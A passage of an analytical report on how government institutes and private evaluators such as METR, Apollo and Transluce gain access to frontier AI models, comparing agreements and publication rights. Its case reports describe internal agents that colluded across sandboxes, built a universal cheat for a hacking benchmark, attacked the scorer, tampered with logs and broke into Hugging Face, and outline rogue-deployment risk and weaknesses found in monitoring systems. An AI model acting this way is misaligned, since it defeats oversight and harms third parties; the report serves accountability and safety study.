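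The episode also shows a weakness in voluntary agreements between countries. AISI can have a good relationship with a developer and still lose access because of a third party. Britain could pass a law requiring access to models sold there, but it might struggle to enforce that law before release against a company whose staff, servers and customers are all abroad.

### Who decides what the public learns

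AISI regularly publishes results under its own name, and some of them embarrass the developers it depends on. Its report on Astra's unauthorised attacks came out on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release. OpenAI's system card had already described independent evaluations with similar findings but, according to Socket, the launch announcement left them out. In December, AISI published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

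These reports show that AISI can publish unfavourable findings, but not whether it needed permission. OpenAI may have had no right to object, or it may have chosen not to use one. The second possibility would be less reassuring, because a developer could object when the findings are worse. Ministers may also have a say in publication, since AISI is part of the government. The prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before they were published, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

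The public learns much less from the American institute. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, so neither institute needed the developer's permission to test it. By August, members of Congress were asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. It still hadn't resumed publishing them by November, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader, and two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

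Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money wouldn't give the public any assurance if the institute kept its findings secret. Tests in classified settings may still help the government prepare for an attack, and some results are too dangerous to publish. But the institute could probably at least say which models it had tested and for how long.

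An agreement can show what access a developer has promised, and a test report can show what an institute did with it, but neither can show what the developer held back. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because nobody outside the developers knows how many models they never offered. AISI's reports are more informative about individual models, but they can list only the scope limits that AISI knew about. If OpenAI had a more capable version of Astra and didn't mention it, AISI would have had no obvious way to find out.

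The table sets out the main cases. "Undisclosed" means that the institute's own announcement or report doesn't say.

| Institute | Developer | Model | Timing | Depth | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US | Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release | No white-box access reported | Joint findings about four weeks after release |
| UK and US | OpenAI | o1 | Before release | No white-box access reported | Joint findings about two weeks after release |
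| UK | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026; start and duration undisclosed | Network access and large token budget; safeguards undisclosed | AISI report; approval terms undisclosed |
| UK | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Not offered before release | None | None |
| UK | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Cyber classifiers off; some reasoning visible | AISI report 25 days after release |
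| UK | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Before release | Cyber safeguards off | AISI report about two weeks after release |
| US | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Undisclosed | Before and after release; duration undisclosed | Safeguards often reduced or removed; access to records undisclosed | Terms undisclosed |

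## Agreements with private evaluators, from short pre-release tests to embedded teams

Private evaluators can only ask AI developers for access to unreleased models. They have less leverage than government institutes, whose governments can threaten to legislate. For years, evaluators mostly ran short tests on informal terms, but in the autumn of 2026, leading developers promised them the same access as an employee.

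### Early tests and reviews

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. ARC warned that it could not reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats this warning and describes METR's early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but METR had no formal arrangements with them. METR wanted to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the companies and would tell the public about anything alarming.

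Outside testing was more common by 2025, but developers still had a large say in how the public heard about it. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among the testers that gave it "an additional layer of validation". It had given outside testers early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3, and reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". An early checkpoint may behave differently from the released model, which was one of ARC's concerns about GPT-4. The survey also let companies report outside testing without naming the testers, in which case nobody could ask the testers what they had found.

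OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives two main reasons for these assessments: to confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims, and to protect against blind spots. A short test of a nearly finished model serves the first purpose better than the second, because a tester with a few days will probably start with the risks the developer already knows about.

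In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, mainly to assess whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions. The evidence included capability tests, an alignment audit, experiments on models with deliberately planted faults, and observations of how released models had behaved. METR had its own measurements of the length of software tasks that several Claude models could complete, but it hadn't made them for this review. It acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the process. The review could therefore show that Anthropic's argument was sound if its evidence was accurate, but METR had limited means of checking that evidence.

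In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic still had a chance to review and edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. The assessment focused on whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that its summary did not cover the model's alignment.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, Clubic reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would embed evaluators too.

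These were public promises without detailed terms. "Employee-level access" is ambiguous because employees' access varies: an engineer who investigates misbehaving agents sees far more than someone in sales. The phrase also does not specify how long evaluators can stay or whether they can publish what they find.

OpenAI gave some more detail ten days later, when it published four areas that it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Security researchers often give software companies such a delay, because an attacker could exploit a weakness that hasn't been fixed. This argument is weaker for findings about the company's own conduct, because publishing that OpenAI skipped one of its safety tests,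 for example, would hardly help an attacker.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic describes the part on external audits as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls.

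On either description, the accord commits companies to much less than the September pledges did. A company could arguably keep its word to the White House by hiring an outside firm to review one set of controls for a month, without giving anyone the access an employee has.

### What evaluators asked for

Evaluators and other researchers tried to influence the terms while companies were still negotiating them. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The signatories welcomed the public support for embedded evaluators from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but wanted companies to meet five conditions.

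First, evaluators should be independent. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Second, each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Third, evaluators should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings, evidence and terms of access. The company could redact only to protect certain critical interests, including intellectual property, privacy and security, and only for a limited time. Fourth, evaluators need protection from retaliation, such as lawsuits or a loss of funding after an unflattering report. Fifth, they should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

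Some signatories work for organisations that hope to do these assessments, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. They stand to gain from rules that would exclude a large consulting firm that does other business with the company. But the rules would also bind them, and many signatories are academics with no such interest.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report publicly on the results. The evaluator and developer must agree on a claim before the assessment starts, which partly answers Cotra's objection that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to check. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers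 give their findings little weight when making decisions.

METR published its proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Interviews need to be private because an engineer may hesitate to tell an outsider that a monitor is unreliable while her manager is listening. METR also said that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

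### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic says that an evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic gives only some of its evaluators full publication rights.

METR, with its team of six, is the only organisation in the top tier. It can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto them. METR can also dispute redactions publicly, so Anthropic could hide a detail but would struggle to hide METR's objection.

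METR still has no access to some information, including customer data and the architecture of the models. The open letter also puts some of this off limits, such as customer data, but not the architecture. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic. The fear has some basis, since METR agreed a month later to assess a training run at OpenAI. As a precaution, METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

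A model's architecture can matter for safety. For example, evaluators who read a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming would want to know if a new design let the model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR may not know when to ask, but its staff can at least ask employees who know the architecture.

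Other critics think the team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave something unreviewed. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

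Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but auditors rarely do. As in the example of the 20 training runs, who picks the sample matters a great deal. Six people who can choose what to examine may learn more than sixty who are given a list of approved documents. Still, they can't justify conclusions about areas they didn't examine, and Krell reasonably wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

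SecureBio, in the bottom tier, published a pilot review of an earlier risk report before it began its current review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while reviewing the company's work.

The middle tier allows publication without approval and provides more information than the bottom tier, but less than METR gets. It isn't clear which tier Accenture will join. In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. The partnership covers testing models' capabilities, simulating attacks and checking whether models behave as intended. But in October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage,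 with more limited access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each organisation examines something different, on different terms.

In the longest published engagement, six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out attempts to subvert it, that models have made no such attempts during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have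 flagged.

The last two claims depend on each other. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that models have attempted subversion inside OpenAI. If the monitors would catch this 90% of the time, finding no attempts lowers the probability to 4%. If they would catch it 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 23%. Apollo can therefore say much more about what models have done if it can also establish how likely OpenAI was to notice an attempt.

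Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, which might make it more sympathetic to the company, but some of that work produced uncomfortable results. Together they found, for example, that models can increasingly favour whatever the grader seems to reward over the user's instructions as training progresses.

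METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. METR will use checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

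METR had wanted a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls it extremely narrow, according to Mowshowitz. But assessing the largest run is better than letting OpenAI choose one, because the company can't easily substitute a run with fewer problems. The largest run may also be among the riskiest, but finding no problems in it would be little evidence about the others. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

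Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of this work in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can also run some of their own tests.

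OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues wanted developers to explain their refusals, and this arrangement at least makes the refusals public. If the two disagree, Transluce can take its complaint to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

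Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training to help the company monitor and debug them. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance because it is done mainly for OpenAI.

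The table compares the agreements at both companies. "Unclear" means that the term remains uncertain.

| Agreement | Object | Access | Staff interviews | Time | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and practices | Roughly that of internal risk assessors, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Staff may talk much as they would to a colleague | Unclear | None | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
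| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Needs approval |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Capabilities, simulated attacks, intended behaviour | More limited than METR's so far | Unclear | Unclear | From Anthropic | More limited than METR's so far |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Approved staff; others through OpenAI | Four months | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence |
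| OpenAI and METR | Largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Unclear | None | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Tests of alignment | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers who can give context | Six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing | One report; redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
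| OpenAI and Goodfire | Training runs and model internals | Internal models and systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics immediately compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that the assessments are short and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Von Arx, who had objected to the lack of Slack access, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's project descriptions, which mention researchers who can provide context to Apollo and Transluce but not to METR. However, OpenAI's general list of what assessors can receive includes discussions with researchers and engineers.

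Mother Jones goes further and argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of its content and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. Its objection to OpenAI having the final say is fair, but different terms aren't necessarily a problem, because an organisation that studies a single training run needs different records from one that studies a set of tests.

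OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It developed its protocols with input from the assessors and says the protocols balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. They cover dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

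The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it got. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is backing away from the pledge or moving toward fulfilling it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. If that goes ahead, it would begin to fill the gap that Mowshowitz identified, because Transluce could see what the company does when a test goes badly.

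Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms, arguing that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. They had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for their dismissal was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were having such conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

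These three former employees know from experience what outsiders could and couldn't see, though they are in a dispute with the company and so aren't neutral. OpenAI is entitled to enforce confidentiality rules, and outsiders can't easily judge whether the dismissals were justified. Whether or not they were, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly. An engineer who isn't sure what she may tell an assessor will probably say less after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs over what they shared with outsiders. Clear written permission to speak would help more than a general assurance that assessors can ask for interviews.

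### Who decides what evaluators can publish

Days before Anthropic announced its tiers, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Another said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Anthropic's final terms for METR support that account, but its terms for SecureBio resemble what the evaluators had feared.

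Under its agreements with Apollo, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the pilot.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employee interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are missing or off limits, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's account.

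There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be wrong or poorly informed and a stray remark shouldn't become a published finding without a check. But the rule works worst for problems that left no records, which are the ones interviews are best at revealing. It therefore matters how many attestations OpenAI declines and on what subjects. One refusal could have many explanations, but several about the same monitor would be hard to dismiss.

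Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. If the released models pass and the internal model fails, the public report will contain only the passing results. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, so it can act on the failure. The assessment might then give the committee considerable assurance about internal models while giving the public none. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved internal agents, give the public a reason to care about these models.

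### Commercial ties

The open letter's rule against other significant commercial business seems to exclude Accenture, which already has a partnership with Anthropic. If Accenture published a damaging report, it could lose other business with Anthropic as well as an evaluation contract. Experiments in other industries suggest that who pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports.

Anthropic might answer that Accenture is far too large to depend on it financially, and so could still meet Anthropic's test of independence. But a financially secure company can still want to keep a valuable partner happy. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled. A big consulting firm can supply many more people than METR, which would help with Krell's complaint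 about team size. Accenture's findings would be more convincing if it had METR's publication rights, because a firm with a conflict of interest should at least show its evidence.

The nonprofit Transluce also has ties to OpenAI, which supplies it with computing power, devices and a temporary workspace, though Transluce and its staff accept no payment. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives. Refusing a deal of that size could be a sign of independence, but a company that OpenAI might want to buy has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

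Developers' choice of evaluator remains a problem even when they don't pay the evaluator. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff, which extends its choice from organisations to people. Screening for security risks is hard to object to, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a tough investigator. Readers could distinguish the two only if Transluce disclosed any rejections.

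### The other signatories

It is unclear what Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have done about outside evaluators since they signed the accord. Google DeepMind and xAI have had agreements with the American government institute since May 2026, but those predate the accord and are mainly for testing models. The open letter welcomed support for embedded evaluators from executives including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, but supporting the idea publicly is much easier than agreeing to let outsiders read internal records.

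The two companies that have announced terms interpret their commitments very differently. METR can examine Anthropic's practices in general, but only one training run at OpenAI. If both arrangements count as keeping the accord, the public can learn very little from a signature about how much an evaluator will see. The other four signatories would need to name their evaluators and disclose the scope, duration and publication rights before anyone could judge how much assurance their commitments give.

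## Case reports: four assessments of 2026 made with deep access

The agreements of October and November 2026 are too recent to judge by their results. But METR had already used deep access in four assessments, two of them with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and it published something about each between May and November. These assessments give a better idea than any contract of what outsiders can learn with such access and how much of it becomes public.

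### Four companies and their internal models

Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and it published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each developer let METR use its most capable internal model of the time and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. A test before release would miss some of this, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

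METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). An agent that can copy itself to a spare server has some of the means, but little opportunity if a monitor reliably catches the copying. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

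METR based this on its own tests of the shared models and of public ones, on what the companies told it, and on system cards and other published work. An outsider can read the published work and repeat the tests of public models, but can't check the rest. METR also knew more about some safeguards than others. At Anthropic, it could draw on its three-week attack on the monitoring systems, a separate project that an Anthropic employee had proposed. METR apparently did nothing similar at the other three companies, so it had to rely more on what they told it.

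The break-in at Hugging Face four months later offers a rough check on METR's judgement. The agents worked together for days in a way nobody had permitted, which would have been surprising if METR had overestimated their motive and opportunity. The break-in doesn't quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment, though, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

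The other terms were weaker, as METR acknowledges. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, so readers can't tell whether any company started and then left. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access for its evaluations, but xAI isn't one of the four. The summary doesn't make clear whether xAI declined, withdrew or was never invited.

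Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. It did not mention the redaction of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR acknowledges that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected the project. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out claims it couldn't defend was reasonable, but if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, the report makes the companies look somewhat better than they did to METR.

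The missing comparisons may matter more. If one of the four developers had much weaker monitoring than the others, its customers and regulators would want to know which one, but a joint conclusion about "internal agents" would hide that.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

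These precautions were reasonable. METR's *Updates* page discloses that attackers stole one of METR's keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A company that shows outsiders the code of its monitoring system has good reason to keep that code off their laptops. The escort is harder to defend if the escort was also present for conversations with staff. METR has since asked developers to allow such conversations in private.

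The researchers found new vulnerabilities at OpenAI. Like the flaws METR found at Anthropic in March, these are real regardless of how narrow the scope was. But the two exercises don't show which company has the better monitors. Both lasted three weeks, but two researchers looked for flaws at OpenAI, while only one did at Anthropic and tested only a subset of its systems. METR reports "several" novel vulnerabilities at Anthropic and "a number of" them at OpenAI.

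The results were also out of date when they were published. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. METR and Redwood published their summary three months later, on 22 October.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but they had not verified this. To do so, they could repeat their attacks and then try close variants, because a patch may block one attack and leave a similar one open. But they would have to go back to OpenAI, and the pilot was over. An agreement that includes a short return visit would give outsiders much more reason to believe that the vulnerabilities are fixed.

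OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important. METR had better terms in the *Frontier Risk Report*, where it could flag an important redaction. Both nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

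There is a good case for keeping the 61 pages private. A detailed account of the monitor's flaws could help attackers, and it could end up in the training data of the models that the monitor is meant to watch. But that doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't disclose that there were redactions, which wouldn't help anyone evade the monitor. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports the evaluators' explanation that the pilot was never intended to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. OpenAI said that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. That is probably true, and the pilot looks like a useful search for bugs. But the public can conclude only that the system had flaws in July and that OpenAI says it has fixed the important ones.

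### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in began with a known failure, so the investigators only had to explain it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned during six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked for METR under contract. They published on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in ended.

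OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), but noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days looking for ways to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

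The investigators' account of the break-in shows other developers that agents may study the software that grades them and may cooperate to do so. It is much more specific, and more useful to those developers, than early accounts, which described the break-in only as an attempt to cheat on a test.

To read all 70,000 messages in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, which was probably the only practical way to cover so much material in the time. But AI agents can misunderstand a message or miss a pattern that nobody told them to look for. An investigator can check their work by reading a random sample herself and comparing the results. Outsiders can't repeat that check, because they have neither the messages nor the prompts.

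According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they didn't faithfully record what had happened. That figure can include only the fakes they recognised. If they recognised half, the real share would be 14%.

In this case, the AI agents under investigation had tried to tamper with the logs, so a developer could hand over everything it has in good faith and still mislead the auditor. Most discussions of audits assume that any tampering would come from the developer. In October, METR argued that the tools developers use to observe their agents should count as security-critical infrastructure. That would protect auditors as well as developers, because full access is of little use to an auditor if the records are false.

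The scope was also narrow. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, while the version of the report by Wijk and colleagues on Redwood's website gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the report can't establish how often OpenAI's agents did similar things in other months.

METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need in a post of 28 July. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. An even deeper investigation would remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changed, which nobody could do in six days. METR also noted that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one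 did. It explains what the agents did and what they seem to have been after, but not why OpenAI's training produced agents that were willing to do it. That question is harder to answer and arguably more important for preventing the next incident.

OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes, so readers can compare the two accounts. Agreement between them would be only weak confirmation, because both rely on OpenAI's records. Hugging Face presumably has records of what reached its servers, which OpenAI doesn't control, but these can't show what the agents wrote to one another. The investigators state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

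### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's research data

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly accelerates the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR published its report on 5 November, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints much of it in German, with a preface by another writer.

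Anthropic gave METR data on the main stages of training and the computing power each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses and forecasts, and interviews with the responsible staff. METR called this access unprecedented. The project is separate from the six-person team that Anthropic announced in October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began well before the embedded programme.

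METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

METR also gives a broader judgement based on all its evidence. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, wrongly presents this range as a forecast of how much the pace could still increase, when the range describes uncertainty about the pace already reached.

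The wide range is justified. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may be where AI improves fastest, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look bigger than it is. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

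They were confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR put little weight on informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because employees answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't mean an equally faster company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to run.

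Deep access clearly affected the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, much of the acceleration that METR describes came from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The published system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure, 1.9, because it included newer models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal scores make that argument very hard to defend, but an outsider would need them to check the 1.9.

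### What Anthropic removed, and why

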